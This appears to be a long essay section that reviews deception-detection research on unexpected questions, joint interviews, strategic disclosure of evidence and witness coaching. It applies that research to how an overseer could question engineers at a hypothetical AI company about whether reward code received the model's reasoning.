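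People who took part in an event can usually remember the answer to an unexpected question about it, while each liar must invent one without knowing what colleagues in other rooms will say. The interviewer then compares the answers to the expected and unexpected questions separately. A group that agrees closely on the expected questions but not on the unexpected ones deserves more suspicion than a group that agrees moderately well on both.

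In 2009, Vrij and colleagues interviewed pairs who had eaten together in a restaurant and pairs who only pretended they had. They asked each person general questions, such as what the pair had done there, and then unexpected ones, such as where the two had sat in relation to the front door. They also asked for a drawing of the restaurant's layout. Lying partners agreed with each other as much as honest partners did on the general questions, but less on the unexpected ones.

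According to the blog of the law firm Bennett and Bennett (2009), agreement on the spatial questions correctly classified 80% of liars but only 60% of truth-tellers. Agreement between the drawings was more accurate overall, correctly classifying 75% of liars and 80% of truth-tellers.

A reader of the blog pointed out that these rates are much less impressive if liars are rare. If 10% of people lie, the spatial test correctly flags 8% of everyone tested but wrongly flags 36%, so 82% of the people it flags are telling the truth. By the same kind of calculation, a poor match between two Larkfield engineers' drawings would raise the estimated probability of lying from 10% to about 29%. That would justify asking for the code but not accusing anyone.

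The drawings may have worked better because liars usually prepare verbal answers. *Drawing on Liars' Lack of Cognitive Flexibility* (Leins and colleagues, 2012) followed up an earlier finding that liars are less consistent than truth-tellers when they describe something once in words and once in a picture. According to Masip and colleagues, the important factor was the switch between formats, rather than drawing itself. Someone who has seen a room can describe or sketch it from the same memory, while someone who has only learned a description has to convert it into a picture. These experiments compared each person's answers with one another, so an overseer could use the method even with a single engineer.

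#### Questions about planning

Questions about planning have also separated honest groups from lying ones. *Discriminating between true and false intent among small cells of suspects* (Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 232 people planned either a mock crime or something innocent, half of them in pairs and half in groups of four, and were questioned individually. Members of honest and lying groups agreed with each other equally well about what they intended to do, but members of honest groups agreed better about how they had planned it. Honest participants also found the planning questions difficult, so an honest engineer may hesitate over them.

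In a second set of experiments, *Detecting False Intent Amongst Small Cells of Suspects*, Mac Giolla and Granhag (2015) also had people plan a mock crime or a neutral task, this time in groups of three. They interviewed 132 people once and another 123 people three times. The results followed a different pattern, with honest groups agreeing more than lying groups on both expected and unexpected questions. This is good evidence for comparing people's answers, but it suggests that the difference between honest and lying groups didn't depend on the unexpected questions.

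These liars did not show the advantage that Granhag and colleagues had found in 2003. The difference in tasks may explain this, since keeping three people's accounts of a fictitious plan consistent could be harder than agreeing on a story about an uneventful lunch. These studies don't show which kind of task is more like concealing a fault in reward code.

Repeating the interviews added little in the 2015 experiments, as between-person consistency hardly changed and individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth-tellers. Masip and colleagues suggest two reasons. The interviewers asked the same "unanticipated" questions each time, so only the first interview could surprise anyone. The three interviews also followed one another almost immediately, so liars had little time to forget what they had invented. An overseer who returns to Larkfield would do better to wait a while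 and ask a new question about the same central fact.

#### Questions about opinions

When a safety claim is a judgement, such as that a risk is "low", an overseer can compare insiders' opinions instead of their memories. Deeb tested a way to do this with 98 people, in pairs who shared strong views on a controversial topic. Each person argued for a true or pretended opinion, then against it. Honest pairs who had prepared gave more similar arguments for their opinion than against it, while lying pairs' arguments were equally similar on both sides.

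An overseer could separately ask two members of Larkfield's safety team for the best reasons to trust the model's written reasoning and the best reasons not to. But if the two agree equally well on both lists, they may just be good at their jobs. Safety researchers, presumably unlike the participants in Deeb's experiment, spend much of their time discussing objections to their own conclusions.

### Where unexpected questions have failed

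An unexpected question may produce useful evidence that the interviewer fails to notice. In *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018) sent 60 students to fetch boxes from a distant building on a university campus and had another 60 pretend to have done so. Ten doctoral students each interviewed twelve participants and immediately judged who was lying. They asked expected questions, unexpected questions about planning, or unexpected questions about space and time. Neither type of unexpected question raised their accuracy above chance.

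Other people who later read the transcripts were better at detecting lies when the questions were unexpected, especially when they were about space and time. The experiment used only single interviewees, so it did not test comparing different people's accounts. Still, it suggests that an overseer should not expect to recognise a lie during the interview, and should wait to judge the answers until they are written down.

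A meta-analysis by Vrij and colleagues found that lie detection was 71% accurate with interview methods that make lying mentally harder, including unexpected questions, compared with 56% for standard interviews. According to Parkhouse and Ormerod, Levine and colleagues objected that the 71% figure combined people's judgements with statistical classification of coded transcripts. People were right 62% of the time, while statistical classification was right 78% of the time.

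The gap was even wider in the experiment that Masip and colleagues describe. The interviewers tried to make lying difficult by demanding quick answers, asking about minor details as well as central ones, and repeating the interview a week later without warning. A statistical rule that used both inconsistencies and evasive answers classified 94% of the participants correctly. The interviewers classified 54% correctly, recognising 71% of the truths and 40% of the lies.

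Masip and colleagues then gave the transcripts to 475 students and 142 police officers. Readers who were told which signs to count were right between 60% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the signs. Those given no instructions were right about 75% of the time. Much of the interviewers' difficulty therefore seems to have come from judging a live conversation. Each interviewer had also heard only one of the two interviews, so could not compare them.

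Evasive answers such as "I don't remember" were the most useful single sign in that experiment, and by themselves classified 87% of participants correctly. An overseer should be very careful about applying this to engineers. The honest participants were describing four tasks they had done immediately before the first interview, whereas an engineer at Larkfield may be trying to recall one of many training runs from a year ago, when "I don't remember" is often the most accurate answer.

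Other experiments found no useful difference. Bogaard, van der Mark and Meijer (2019), in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, asked 77 students about their plans for a university computer. Some planned to install presentation software, and others planned to install a virus but used the software as a cover story. The liars' answers were as detailed and plausible as the truth-tellers', on both expected and unexpected questions. Of the 13 earlier experiments on intentions listed in the paper, some found that liars gave fewer details, others found no difference, and three found that liars gave more in at least some conditions. Like Parkhouse and Ormerod, Bogaard and colleagues tested single interviewees, so their results count more against judging one person's answers than against comparing several people's.

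Vernham and colleagues report that studies comparing group members' accounts classified people as lying or honest with roughly 60% to 100% accuracy. The higher figures probably overstate what an overseer could achieve. A rule that researchers fit to a few dozen groups will often do worse on new groups. The experiments also compare groups in which everyone lies with groups in which everyone is honest, whereas at Larkfield one manager might lie while four engineers sincerely repeat what they have heard. Vernham and colleagues call for research on such mixed groups, and note that only a few studies have involved groups larger than pairs.

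Familiarity is a further problem. A student who never visited the restaurant has to invent its entire layout. A Larkfield engineer who lies about the reward code has real memories of nearly everything else, including the office, the other engineers and the rest of the software. Two such engineers could draw the rest of the system accurately but leave out the same connection. Deeb's thesis concludes that familiarity with an event seems to help both liars and truth-tellers stay consistent. An unexpected question will therefore be of little use at Larkfield unless a truthful answer would contradict the lie. For example, asking where people sat at a meeting won't help if the meeting happened and the engineers are lying only about what they decided there.

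### Questioning people together

Thirteen of the 20 studies in Vernham and colleagues' review interviewed people separately, and the other seven interviewed them together. Answers in a joint interview aren't independent, but the interviewer can observe how people remember something as a group. People who have shared an experience often know who remembers which part. They prompt each other, correct mistakes and finish each other's sentences. Liars who share only a script have less to prompt or correct.

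Scientific American's *Group Interrogation Reveals Liars* describes an experiment with more than 40 pairs. Half the pairs were told to steal £10 and then convince an interviewer they were innocent, while the others heard only that the money had gone missing. In joint interviews, the truth-tellers interrupted each other four times as often as the liars and were much more likely to add to or correct a partner's account.

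Counting interruptions at Larkfield would be risky because an engineer sitting beside the head of training may keep quiet out of deference, or because company meetings are usually polite. Vernham and colleagues expect low-status members of a group to be reluctant to disagree with high-status ones, but they found no deception experiments that tested the effect of rank, and pairs of students in a laboratory are usually equals.

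Joint interviews can also damage the evidence. People may come to remember a colleague's mistake as their own experience, or go along with a colleague's version even when they remember something different. Although people can prompt each other to recall more than they would alone, Vernham and colleagues note that several people questioned separately sometimes provide more information in total than the same number questioned together. If the overseer wants to know whether three engineers independently saw the reasoning in the reward code's input, a group discussion could remove the only chance to find out.

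Separate interviews should therefore come first at Larkfield. Researchers have not established which order works best for detecting lies, but interviewing people separately first lets the overseer record their answers before they hear what the others say. A later joint interview would be most useful for resolving a specific disagreement. For example, two engineers might realise within a minute that one was describing the software before a change and the other after it.

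The overseer could also ask for details that someone else can check. In *Applying the verifiability approach to deception detection in alibi witness situations*, Vernham, Vrij and colleagues compared pairs who had completed a mission together with pairs in which one person had done it alone while the other committed a mock theft. Everyone first wrote an individual statement. The honest pairs gave more checkable details showing that they had been together. At Larkfield, such details might include a message in which one engineer asked another about the reward code, or a review that both signed. The overseer can ask for these records even if the engineers remember the conversation differently.

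### Three questions for Larkfield

The overseer's questions should be about something central to an engineer's work, have answers that a lie about the reward code would change, and be hard to answer by guessing. The overseer could ask several people each of the following questions separately, after they have answered the obvious question of whether any reward code received the reasoning.

**"Please draw the path from the model's output to its reward in an environment you built, and mark where the reasoning is removed."** An honest engineer who built the environment should know this path from writing and repairing the code, without having to remember any dates. Asking for a drawing also changes the format, since a prepared answer to the obvious question will usually be in words.

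Suppose one engineer marks a shared component that removes the reasoning before any reward code runs, and a second, who worked on the same environment, marks a few lines in that environment's own code. Both may be honest if the design changed between their periods of work. The difference still matters, because if each team had to remove the reasoning itself, any team could have forgotten to. The overseer should then ask to see the removal step in every environment. If one drawing shows no removal, the engineers disagree about whether the claim is true, and the overseer needs the code for that environment before reaching a conclusion.

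**"The last time a reward looked wrong, what did you open to find out why, and what text could you see there?"** Engineers often investigate strange rewards and tend to remember the puzzling cases. A group that had agreed to deny the leak might not have agreed on what to say its debugging tools display.

If one engineer says they saw the model's reasoning in the reward code's input and another says that only the final answer ever appeared there, they may have used different tools. One tool might show the whole transcript even though the reward code received only part of it. The overseer can ask both engineers to open the same episode in the tools they named. If the contradiction remains when they use the same tool on the same version of the code, it is much stronger evidence against Larkfield's claim.

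An interviewer could ask an engineer, "Who asked you whether the sentence in the system card was true, and what did you check before you answered?" This question resembles the planning questions that separated honest from lying groups in Sooniste and colleagues' experiment, because it concerns how the company arrived at its claim. An honest engineer can answer it easily, even if the answer is "nobody asked me".

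Suppose the head of communications says that every training team confirmed the sentence, but engineers from three teams say that nobody contacted them. This would show that the word "never" had much less support than a reader would assume, though not that any reward code received the reasoning. The question can therefore help even when everyone sincerely believes the claim.

For each question, the overseer also needs to know how much honest engineers at Larkfield normally disagree. The overseer could find out by asking them to make the same kind of drawing for a part of the system that nobody disputes and whose code the overseer has already read. If those drawings differ as much as the drawings of the reward code, the mismatch about the reward code is only weak evidence that someone is being misleading.

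The interviews should take place close together, ideally on the same day, because the first engineer may tell the others what the overseer asked. If that isn't possible, the overseer can prepare several questions about the same fact and ask later interviewees ones that earlier interviewees haven't heard. But to compare answers directly, at least two people must answer the same question before they have a chance to talk to each other.

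## Withholding evidence until the interviewee has answered

An overseer may already have a record that bears on Larkfield's claim, such as a configuration file listing the text the reward code received. If the interviewer shows an engineer this file at the start, a dishonest engineer can make up a story that fits it. In the strategic use of evidence (SUE) technique, the interviewer plans questions around the evidence but discloses it only after the person has given an account.

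SUE relies on statement-evidence consistency, the only kind of consistency that clearly separated liars from truth-tellers in the meta-analyses above. In experiments, liars generally contradict evidence more often when they don't know the interviewer has it, although the size of the difference is uncertain. Withholding evidence is harder for an overseer of an AI company than for a laboratory interviewer, because the developer usually supplies the records and so knows what the overseer has seen.

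### Why liars contradict evidence they don't know about

Suppose a thief has left fingerprints on a briefcase and doesn't know that the police found them. According to Hartwig's *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), the thief will tend to leave out the briefcase when an interviewer asks for a general account of the day. When the interviewer asks directly about it, the thief must either admit something that looks bad or deny something that the interviewer may be able to prove. The mock thieves in Hartwig's experiments tended to deny it. Drawing on research on learning, she compares the omission to avoiding a threat and the denial to escaping one that has already arrived. But she proposed the comparison after seeing the results, so the experiments did not test it.

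An innocent person who touched the same briefcase has less reason to hide it. Hartwig asked 82 mock suspects how they had approached their interviews. About 61% of the liars had planned a strategy beforehand, compared with 38% of the truth-tellers, whose most common approach was to tell the story as it happened. The truth-tellers were also more likely to expect the interviewer to believe them (83%, compared with 51% of the liars).

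May, Granhag and Tekin (2017) add in *Interviewing Suspects in Denial* that guilty people answer according to what they think the interviewer knows. They see no point in hiding a fact the interviewer already has, so they tend to admit it and conceal the rest. An interviewer who discloses all the evidence at the start therefore shows them how little they need to admit.

### Planning the questions

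Hartwig's training course for police used the example of a suspect whose car had been near a crime scene. The interviewer first writes down this evidence, then every innocent explanation for it. For example, the suspect may have lent the car to a friend or parked there to go shopping.

The interviewer starts with a broad request, such as asking the suspect to describe the day. The interviewer then asks whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove. The interviewer also asks who else had the keys, in case the suspect lent the car to someone. None of these questions reveals that anyone saw the car.

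A suspect who says that the car stayed at home and that nobody else could have driven it has ruled out the innocent explanations before knowing why they matter. If the suspect instead says that a friend borrowed it, the police can check that claim, which the suspect made before there was any pressure to invent an excuse. The interviewer discloses the evidence only after the suspect has answered, then asks the suspect to explain any conflict with it.

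Some psychologists hope that listing innocent explanations also makes interviewers less inclined to presume guilt. In *Strategic disclosure of evidence*, Sukumar, Wade and Hodgson (2016) wrote that they knew of no scientific evidence that it does.

The interviewer can also disclose a single piece of evidence in stages. In the Evidence Framing Matrix, the interviewer starts with a weak, vague description of the evidence and moves towards a strong, precise one. *Behind closed doors* (Sukumar, Hodgson and Wade, 2016) gives the example of a murder suspect. The interviewer first mentions information that the suspect visited a certain place, such as a hotel, and ends by revealing camera footage of the suspect entering the victim's room with a weapon. A liar might admit to visiting the hotel after the vague version, deny going upstairs, and then have to change the story again when the footage appears,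 having contradicted their own earlier statements as well as the evidence.

### What the experiments found

In *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2005) had some students steal money from a briefcase in a shop and others run an innocent errand that required them to touch the same briefcase, so witness statements and fingerprints implicated both groups. When interviewers disclosed this evidence at the start, liars and truth-tellers mentioned the incriminating facts equally often, and both groups seldom contradicted those facts. When interviewers waited until the end, liars left out more of the facts than truth-tellers and contradicted more of them when asked specific questions.

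The researchers showed recordings of 58 interviews to 116 observers, who were right 61.7% of the time after late disclosure and 42.9% after early disclosure. The late-disclosure figure is only modestly better than the 54% average for unaided judgement, and much of the gap between the two conditions comes from observers' poor accuracy after early disclosure. After late disclosure, they recognised about two-thirds of the lies but only a little over half of the truths, so they mistook many honest suspects for liars.

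The most impressive result comes from a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, in which 82 police trainees each interviewed one mock suspect. Half of the trainees had spent about three hours learning to pick out incriminating facts from a case file, ask about them without revealing them, and disclose them at the end. These trainees judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others, who interviewed however they liked. Liars contradicted the evidence more when they faced a trained interviewer, but truth-tellers did not.

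Hartwig's percentages imply that the trained group caught 18 of 21 liars and believed 17 of 20 truth-tellers. If an overseer with the same error rates initially put the chance that someone was lying at 20%, a verdict of "lying" would raise it to about 59%, compared with only about 24% for an overseer with the untrained group's error rates. But the trained group's results come from just 41 interviews, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 93%.

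Experience does not seem to replace the method. In another of Hartwig's experiments, 30 police officers who averaged almost 22 years of service questioned mock suspects in their own way. They were right 56.7% of the time, exactly as often as when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

SUE training later helped American officers too, though they started from a lower accuracy. In an experiment published in 2016, 59 law enforcement officers each questioned someone who had either committed a simulated security breach or done a harmless task. Trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained officers 43%. An overseer planning interviews should expect accuracy closer to 65% than to the earlier experiment's 85%, because the American officers were working professionals and the evidence in a real company will be messier than in either experiment.

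#### Disclosing evidence in stages

*Eliciting Cues to Deception by Tactical Disclosure of Evidence* (Granhag, Stromwall and colleagues, 2013) reports the first test of the Evidence Framing Matrix. The researchers assigned 195 mock suspects, some guilty and some innocent, to early disclosure of the evidence, late disclosure all at once, or late disclosure in steps of increasing strength and precision. Stepwise disclosure produced the largest differences between guilty and innocent suspects, especially in how much their statements contradicted the evidence. Late disclosure all at once produced smaller but still significant differences.

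Granhag, Rangmar and Strömwall then tried the same three tactics on groups in *Small Cells of Suspects* (2014). With stepwise disclosure, guilty suspects contradicted the evidence, themselves and each other more than innocent ones did. This is encouraging for an overseer at Larkfield, because consistency between people has been an unreliable sign of lying in other experiments. Withheld evidence may work much like an unanticipated question, since each group member must decide alone what to say about it.

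The group experiment was small, however. Its 126 participants were in groups of three, so there were only about seven groups for each combination of guilt and tactic. That is too few to support Vernham and colleagues' conclusion that specific interview techniques can eliminate the problems of judging people by their consistency.

Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether gradual disclosure is better than waiting until the end. Dando and Bull (2011) trained five police officers to question people who had played either terrorists or builders in a computer game. With gradual disclosure, the officers recognised 67% of the liars and 74% of the truth-tellers. With late disclosure, they recognised 54% of the liars and 42% of the truth-tellers, no better overall than with early disclosure. But Sukumar and colleagues also describe an experiment on mock terrorist acts, such as moving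 bomb materials, in which late disclosure produced more signs of lying than gradual disclosure.

#### Pooling the results

In 2014 Hartwig, Granhag and Luke combined the results of eight experiments. According to Sukumar and colleagues, the combined results showed that liars contradicted the evidence more than truth-tellers did, and that the difference was larger when interviewers disclosed the evidence late. Hartwig, Granhag and Luke had all helped to develop or test the method, so an independent check was valuable.

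Oleszkiewicz and Watson's update, *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021), confirmed that guilty suspects contradict evidence more than innocent ones, and that guilty suspects do so more under late or gradual disclosure than under early disclosure. But it found signs of small-study effects, where smaller experiments report larger differences, so Oleszkiewicz and Watson advise considerable caution about the size of some of the effects.

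A newer experiment supports the basic finding about timing. Polman, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies*, interviewed 101 people by video about a theft they had pretended to commit. People contradicted the evidence and themselves more often when it was disclosed late. The strength of the evidence made no clear difference, but the researchers' attempts to vary it did not consistently change how strong people thought it was, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether strength matters.

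Every participant in that experiment played a guilty person. The results show that late disclosure can draw more contradictions from liars, but a likelihood ratio also depends on how often honest people contradict the evidence, which the experiment didn't measure. Sukumar and colleagues note that innocent people can be mistaken about where they were, or lie to protect someone else or keep an unrelated secret.

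### Using evidence to learn more

An overseer who has a configuration file for one environment will probably also want to know about environments for which they have no evidence. May and colleagues tested whether evidence about one part of a crime could persuade people to reveal another part. They had 88 people carry out a mock crime in three phases. The interviewer had evidence about two phases and none about the third.

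In two versions of the interview, the interviewer asked about each of the first two phases before disclosing the evidence about it. In the confrontational version, the interviewer pointed out contradictions and moved on. In the non-judgemental version, the interviewer let the suspect respond and avoided passing judgement. The non-judgemental version produced more new information about the third phase than early disclosure did, probably because suspects had twice seen the interviewer ask about something already known and so overestimated what the interviewer knew about the rest.

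The best way to handle a contradiction is still unclear. In an earlier experiment that May and colleagues describe, confronting people without letting them reply produced more new information than disclosing the evidence early, but asking them to explain themselves did not. Some suspects had apparently given up on explaining and went on withholding information.

The Shift-of-Strategy approach, which researchers at the University of Gothenburg are developing, also uses evidence to encourage people to talk. The interviewer challenges statements that conflict with the evidence, without accusing anyone, so that the interviewee comes to see withholding information as a poor way to appear innocent. Only one laboratory test of the approach existed before Lina Nyström's thesis, *Changing the Game*, which she defended in December 2025. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Strategic presentation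 of evidence makes criminal suspects reveal more information*, she ran five experiments with more than 800 interviews. Guilty participants tended to reveal more under this approach than when the interviewer asked questions without disclosing any evidence. One experiment included innocent participants, who shared as much under either method.

Disclosing evidence late may not be enough by itself, since Polman and colleagues found that it produced no more new information than disclosing it early. Nyström says the approach needs enough evidence to structure the questioning, so a single file might not support it. She adds that interviewers should never lie about their evidence. At Larkfield, a bluff would also be easy to expose, because the engineers know their systems far better than the overseer does.

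### The lawyers' objection

Defence lawyers argue that withholding evidence is unfair to the person answering. Sukumar and colleagues explain that a lawyer who doesn't know the evidence can't judge whether a client has a good defence, and so can't give useful advice on whether to answer. In *Sapan v. Turkey* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that keeping the case file from a lawyer can seriously hamper that advice.

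Withholding evidence may also lead the interviewee to give no account at all. Sukumar and colleagues gave criminal defence lawyers descriptions of a burglary case and asked how they would advise the suspect. Lawyers who saw the evidence before the interview generally gave advice about the case itself. Those who learned of it only during the interview frequently recommended silence or demanded disclosure. Some lawyers report using the first interview to find out what evidence the police have, then requesting a second in which the client answers.

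Surprise could also make the answers worse. Lawyers told the researchers that unexpected evidence can unsettle clients and lead them to contradict themselves. An interviewer might then mistake a truthful person's distress for deceit.

The main reply is that early disclosure damages the account in another way, because a confession may then contain only what the person has just heard, and nobody can tell whether it comes from memory. Holding back details therefore helps to identify false confessions as well as lies. Interviewees can still respond to the evidence, because SUE includes disclosing it and giving them an opportunity to explain.

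Sukumar and colleagues explain in *Behind closed doors* that, since 2014, police in England and Wales have had to give suspects enough information before an interview to understand why they are under suspicion, but can still withhold most of the evidence. In their other paper, they suggest an untested but possible solution in which police disclose the type and quality of their evidence beforehand and hold back some critical details.

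That compromise would suit Larkfield. A week before the interviews, the overseer could announce that they will cover the reward code for the released model and that the overseer holds configuration files and incident tickets from the spring, without saying which ones. Lawyers could then advise staff about their legal position, and engineers could refresh their memories. The overseer could also promise that everyone will see the relevant records and have five working days to correct their answers before it reaches a conclusion.

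Larkfield's engineers are not in police custody, so the argument about fairness is weaker for them than for an arrested suspect. But they may lose their jobs or face penalties, and if they stay silent on a lawyer's advice, the overseer will have no answers to compare.

### Employees are not mock thieves

Every thief in these experiments knew about the theft, and every innocent person knew what they had done, so contradicting the evidence was a fairly good sign of lying. But Larkfield's engineers are defending their employer's claim, often about work that other people did. An engineer who never knew that the reward code for office tasks received the reasoning will contradict the configuration file without lying.

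The overseer can therefore treat a contradiction as suspicious only with evidence that this particular person knew about the fault. Laboratory research offers little help, because Vernham and colleagues found no experiments on how the spread of knowledge within a group affects signs of deceit.

Motives also differ. A mock thief who fails to convince the interviewer loses at most a small reward, whereas a Larkfield manager may want to protect colleagues, a bonus or the company's reputation. The manager may also see an evasive answer as loyalty rather than lying. But an employee who personally did nothing wrong has less to fear from the truth than a thief does, and may be relieved to tell it.

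Unlike a thief who can hope that nobody saw the car, employees also know that their work leaves records, such as old versions of the code stored with names and dates. May and colleagues' reasoning suggests that an engineer who assumes the overseer has read these records should be more willing to admit what is in them. The overseer would then see fewer contradictions but learn more of the truth.

### The configuration file and the incident ticket

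Suppose the overseer holds two records from Larkfield. The first is a configuration file for the office-tasks environment, dated 3 March, with a setting that sends the "full transcript" to the reward code. The second is a ticket from the system where staff report faults. An engineer wrote in the ticket on 14 March that reasoning was appearing in the reward code's input, and the head of training replied, "Will fix for the next run." Larkfield published its system card in June.

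The records look damning, but they don't prove that the claim is false. The overseer should list the innocent explanations and prepare a question to test each one without revealing what the records contain:

| Possible innocent explanation | Question to ask before disclosure |
| --- | --- |
| Staff used the file only for a trial run | Which training runs contributed to the released model, and what settings did each use? |
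| Another component removed the reasoning before the reward code ran | What happens to the model's output before the reward code receives it? |
| The reward code received the reasoning but ignored it | Which parts of its input does the reward code use to calculate a score? |
| Staff discarded the affected training and restarted from an earlier saved copy of the model | Did you ever go back to an earlier copy, and why? |
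| The head of training has forgotten the ticket | What problems with reward code came to your attention in the spring, and how did you deal with them? |

The engineers can answer the first four questions, although some may need to look up details. If the overseer skipped these questions and showed the file right after a denial, a dishonest engineer could choose whichever explanation seemed hardest to disprove. Once an engineer has said that every run used the same settings and that nobody went back to an earlier copy, they have far fewer explanations left.

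An honest engineer might mention the restart without being asked. The overseer should then look for the saved copy and check whether training resumed from a point before 3 March. If it did, the released model never learned from the affected episodes, and Larkfield's claim could be true of that model.

After finishing the questions, the overseer can disclose the file in stages. They might first say that they have information about the office-tasks environment in the spring, then that it concerns what the reward code received, and then that it comes from a configuration file dated 3 March, before showing the setting itself. After each stage, the overseer asks whether the engineer wants to add or change anything. Each description is true, and none implies that the overseer has other evidence.

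With several interviewees, the overseer should collect everyone's first account before disclosing anything to anyone, and then call people back to discuss the records.

#### Who knew about the fault

If the innocent explanations fail, the configuration file shows that the claim is false, whatever the engineers say. The interviews are then useful mainly for finding out who knew, how many environments the fault affected, and why the word "never" stayed in the system card. The ticket is more useful than the file for finding out who knew, because it shows that the head of training heard about the fault three months before publication.

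Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the head of training is hiding what they knew. The overseer asks the head of training whether anyone ever reported such a problem, and they say no. If someone hiding it would say no 60% of the time, and an honest person would say no 15% of the time because they had forgotten the ticket, the likelihood ratio is 4. The probability of concealment rises to 50%.

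Now suppose the overseer first asks about the office-tasks environment, faults in the spring and what changed between runs. These questions might reduce the chance of honest forgetting to 5%. They might also persuade some dishonest people to admit the problem, cutting the chance of a false denial to 50%. A dishonest person would then be 10 times as likely as an honest one to deny the problem, and a denial would raise the probability of concealment to about 71%. These figures are invented, but they show why specific questions protect honest people as well as exposing dishonest ones. Honest people are more likely to remember the problem when asked this way, so a denial is stronger evidence of concealment.

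### When the developer supplies the evidence

In the experiments, the evidence came from witnesses and fingerprints, and the suspects had no control over what the interviewer received. An overseer, however, usually has to ask the company for its records. If the overseer requests the office-tasks configuration file by name, Larkfield's lawyers will know that it matters and can discuss it with every engineer before the interviews. Withholding the file during the interviews then no longer helps, because everyone involved has already seen it. The next section covers how people behave when somebody has explained SUE to them.

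A broad request for records reveals less about what the overseer suspects than a narrow one. If the overseer asks for all configuration files and incident tickets from January to June, Larkfield may have to hand over thousands of them. Its lawyers could still search for embarrassing ones, but they could not easily prepare every interviewee for every record. It helps if the overseer makes such requests routinely, months before anyone plans an interview, so that a request doesn't hint at a particular suspicion.

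The overseer could also search the company's systems directly, with read-only access. Larkfield may reasonably want the search done on its own premises, because its training code is valuable. But its computers could then record every file the overseer opens. The overseer could ask Larkfield to keep that log from interviewees, and could open many irrelevant files so that anyone who did read the log would learn little.

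The best evidence to use in SUE may come from outside the company. A contractor that built the office-tasks environment would have its own copy of the specification. A cloud provider may know when a run started and stopped, which could show whether staff restarted it. Former employees can describe which records exist and what staff call them, even if they kept no documents. Weapons inspectors in Iraq similarly compared what officials told them with import records.

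Evidence from a current employee needs more care, because disclosing the ticket to the head of training could expose whoever passed it on, especially if few people had access to it. The overseer could first obtain the same ticket through a broad request, so that its source is no longer obvious. If that isn't possible, it may be better to ask questions based on the ticket without ever disclosing it, though the head of training would then have no chance to explain it.

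The overseer can also use SUE's order of events without holding any secret evidence. Each engineer first describes what the reward code received, then opens the configuration file while the overseer watches. Neither needs to have seen the file beforehand. The engineer knows a check is coming, so this will probably produce fewer contradictions than a real surprise would. But the engineer has to commit to an account before looking, and can explain any mismatch immediately.

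All of this assumes that the records are genuine. As a safeguard, Larkfield could calculate a hash of each configuration file when training begins and give the hashes to the overseer. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing the file would almost certainly change the hash. The overseer could therefore detect later edits without having seen the original file. Matching hashes don't prove that a file was accurate when staff wrote it, or that Larkfield supplied a hash for every file. To look for omissions, the overseer could compare the list of files with the cloud provider's list of runs. A regulator may also have legal powers to demand records or stop a company from deleting them.

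Some records will be missing for innocent reasons, as happened when Anthropic's faulty filter setting also switched off logging. If Larkfield can't produce the settings for a run in March, the overseer has no evidence for an interviewee to contradict, and should not treat the gap as a contradiction. It is still worth asking several people separately what the missing file contained, who last used it and when they noticed it was gone.

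## Coached interviewees

Larkfield's engineers will probably prepare for their interviews. The company's lawyers will want to meet them to explain the process, and a careful engineer will look up what they did last spring. Both can make the answers more accurate. But a company can also use the lawyers' meetings to tell people what to say, as many factories have done before labour audits. Factory audits provide better evidence on coaching than laboratory experiments do, because factory workers have jobs to lose.

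### Where preparation becomes coaching

| Preparation | Example at Larkfield | Effect on the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explaining the procedure | A lawyer tells an engineer who will ask the questions and how long the interview will take | Little, apart from calming nerves |
| Refreshing memory | An engineer rereads their own code and messages from March | Fewer honest mistakes |
| Agreeing on wording | Five engineers agree that "reward" does not include data filters | Fewer misunderstandings, but perhaps fewer real disagreements too |
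| Supplying answers | A manager tells an engineer to say that the reasoning was always removed | The overseer hears the manager's answer from someone else |
| Threatening | A manager says that nobody who mentions the incident ticket will be promoted | People who know about the fault keep quiet |

Supplying answers or threatening interviewees is clearly coaching, while explaining the procedure clearly isn't. Refreshing an interviewee's memory may change their answer, but only by replacing a faulty memory with something they once knew.

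An overseer has good reason to encourage engineers to refresh their memories. In the earlier calculation, at least one contradiction among five answers raised the chance that the claim was false from 10% to 29%. If rereading their own records cut each engineer's chance of an honest mistake from 5% to 2%, the same result would raise the chance that the claim was false to 49%. But an engineer who has just reread the records will also know what the overseer may have found in them.

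Agreeing on wording is harder to classify. Suppose Larkfield's lawyers give everyone a list of approved phrases. Definitions of "reward" and "filter" would make the answers clearer, and the overseer could use the same definitions in the questions. But the list might also include the sentence "No reward code was designed to use the reasoning," which would be true even if some reward code had received the reasoning by accident. If an engineer would otherwise have mentioned the accident but recites this sentence instead, the lawyers have coached the engineer into giving a true but misleading answer. A simple test is whether Larkfield would be willing to show the overseer the list.

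A lawyer who briefs five engineers together can coach them without meaning to. Suppose the lawyer asks whether anyone remembers reasoning reaching the reward code, and the most senior engineer says no. A junior engineer who vaguely remembers a fault in March may decide they are mistaken and change their answer, although nobody told them to lie. Even if nobody's answer changes, the overseer can no longer treat the five answers as independent. The lawyer could avoid both problems by explaining the procedure to the group and discussing the facts with each engineer alone.

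Advising interviewees not to speculate is reasonable, but it can lead them to leave out evidence. An engineer may have seen the model's reasoning in a debugging tool without knowing whether the reward code received it. If they take the advice strictly, they may not mention what they saw. The overseer can avoid this by asking separately what the engineer saw and what they suspected.

### Interviewees who know the method

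Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2022) note in *The effect of using countermeasures in interpreter-absent and interpreter-present interviews* that liars prepare for interviews and can do so by searching the internet for interview protocols. Larkfield's lawyers could easily find out about SUE this way.

*Countermeasures Against the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2015) describes an experiment in which mock suspects carried out either a simulated offence or a harmless version of the same activities. Before the interview, the researchers told some of them which of the technique's tactics the interviewer was likely to use. Guilty suspects who knew about the tactics planned differently and chose more forthcoming strategies than other guilty suspects, but they were still less forthcoming than innocent suspects. The researchers concluded that the information changed guilty suspects' strategies relatively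 little.

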